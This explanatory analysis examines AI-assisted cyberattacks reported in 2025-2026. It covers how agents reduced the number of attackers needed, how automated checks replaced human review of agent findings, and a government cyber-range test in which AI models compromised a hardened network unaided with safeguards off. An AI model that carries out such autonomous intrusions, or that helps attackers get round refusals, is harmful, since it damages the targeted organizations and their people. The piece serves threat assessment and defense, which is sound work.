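Anthropic wrote in 2025 that less experienced groups could "now potentially" carry out such attacks. It made a much stronger claim in a heading of its 2026 report, that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers". The cases only partly support this, because they don't separate attacks that needed less skill from attacks that only needed fewer people.

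There is strong evidence that attacks now take fewer people. One hacktivist broke into at least 14 organizations, and Unit 42 thinks one operator or a small group ran the whole Cairn campaign. Klein estimated that the September 2025 campaign would have taken about ten people without AI. By 2026, one person could attack dozens of organizations and store, search and exploit what they stole.

The attackers' skill is harder to judge. The students in GTG-10007 sound like beginners, but they studied computing and one had already interned at a security company. The Zhuhai hacker, a self-described security researcher, maintained a system for collecting news of serious flaws. The person behind GTG-50029 used an undocumented flaw to get into at least four websites, but Claude helped develop the attack, and Anthropic doesn't say how much the person already knew.

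The ShinyHunters cases are probably the best support for Anthropic's claim. According to Anthropic, the operators often didn't understand the systems they had broken into, and they left the details to the AI. But they were already experienced thieves who knew which data was worth money. The AI seems to have supplied knowledge of particular technologies more than knowledge of crime.

There is no study of novices who tried and failed. Companies report successful or unusual attacks, so even a hundred beginners who failed with Cairn would leave almost no public record. The Zhuhai hacker's agent failed at every attempt, and the public knows about it only because the agent exposed its own logs.

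AI has reduced the skill advantage of state hackers over lone criminals, though CyberScoop summarized Anthropic's report as saying that AI had removed it. GTG-20006 targeted particular hotel guests, including Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers, by compromising at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi. Such an operation depends on knowing who matters to a government and waiting for them to travel. None of the lone attackers in Anthropic's report did anything comparable.

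### Do errors still limit autonomy?

Anthropic concluded in 2025 that Claude's false reports were an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Agents still made mistakes in 2026, as the Zhuhai hacker found, but attackers had worked out how to operate with fewer human checks.

One way was to have software check the agents' findings. GTG-50020's system tested again whether a finding gave working access before accepting it. GTG-50029 had agents compare findings from different models, and GTG-10007 instructed its agents to require evidence. Software can test a password as well as a person can, so these checks address the weakness that had taken up the operators' time in 2025. They can't catch everything, though, and Anthropic gives no figures for how well they worked.

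Some errors also matter less when an attempt takes few resources. The Cairn agents that spent 16 hours on a university's systems achieved nothing, but the operator lost only some computing time and could try another target. Errors that alert a defender or expose the attacker are more serious, and automated checks of stolen credentials don't prevent them.

Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that humans were still heavily involved in choosing targets, making money from the results and reviewing the output. Humans would probably keep those decisions even if agents never made a mistake. Software has started to replace only the reviews that protected operators from false reports.

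The strongest evidence about what agents can do alone comes from tests. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network unaided in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, so thirty attempts, one for each organization GTG-1002 targeted, would cost about $5,000.

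The network was hardened and the institute had not deliberately left a way in, so both models had to do original security research to succeed. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded, and no model had beaten even the institute's smaller, weakly defended network until April. Outside the institute's tests, GTG-10007's agents had also helped find several previously unknown flaws in a major security product, which the group confirmed in its own lab.

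The institute's test was easier than a real attack because OpenAI's safeguards were off, a setup error gave the models extra starting access, and nobody was defending the network. The extra access perhaps matters least, since the attackers in Unit 42's November overview routinely gained initial access themselves before handing over to an agent. The safeguards matter more, because a hacker using OpenAI's public service would face refusals and might lose the account, as the Zhuhai hacker apparently did.

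The absence of defenders is the largest source of uncertainty. Agents work fast and leave unusual traces, so an alert security team could disconnect them partway through. But many organizations have no such team at night, and in the ten-hour breach the agents got through several layers of a real company's security. CyberScoop reported in August that Unit 42 thought AI had shifted the balance of power from defenders to attackers. Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells products for this problem, but the institute, which doesn't, has since published results that also suggest a shift toward attackers.

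Anthropic's 2025 statement was correct about the models of that time, but as a forecast it held for about a year. The errors that made Claude dependent on its operators no longer prevent the best models from completing a difficult intrusion alone, at least when nobody is trying to stop them. No public case from 2026 shows hackers giving an agent that much freedom against a well-defended organization, possibly because they lacked access to a capable enough model without safeguards. The open model Kimi K3 completed a simulated intrusion only about three months after Mythos Preview did. If open models continue to follow that closely, attackers could be running something comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra on their own computers during 2027.
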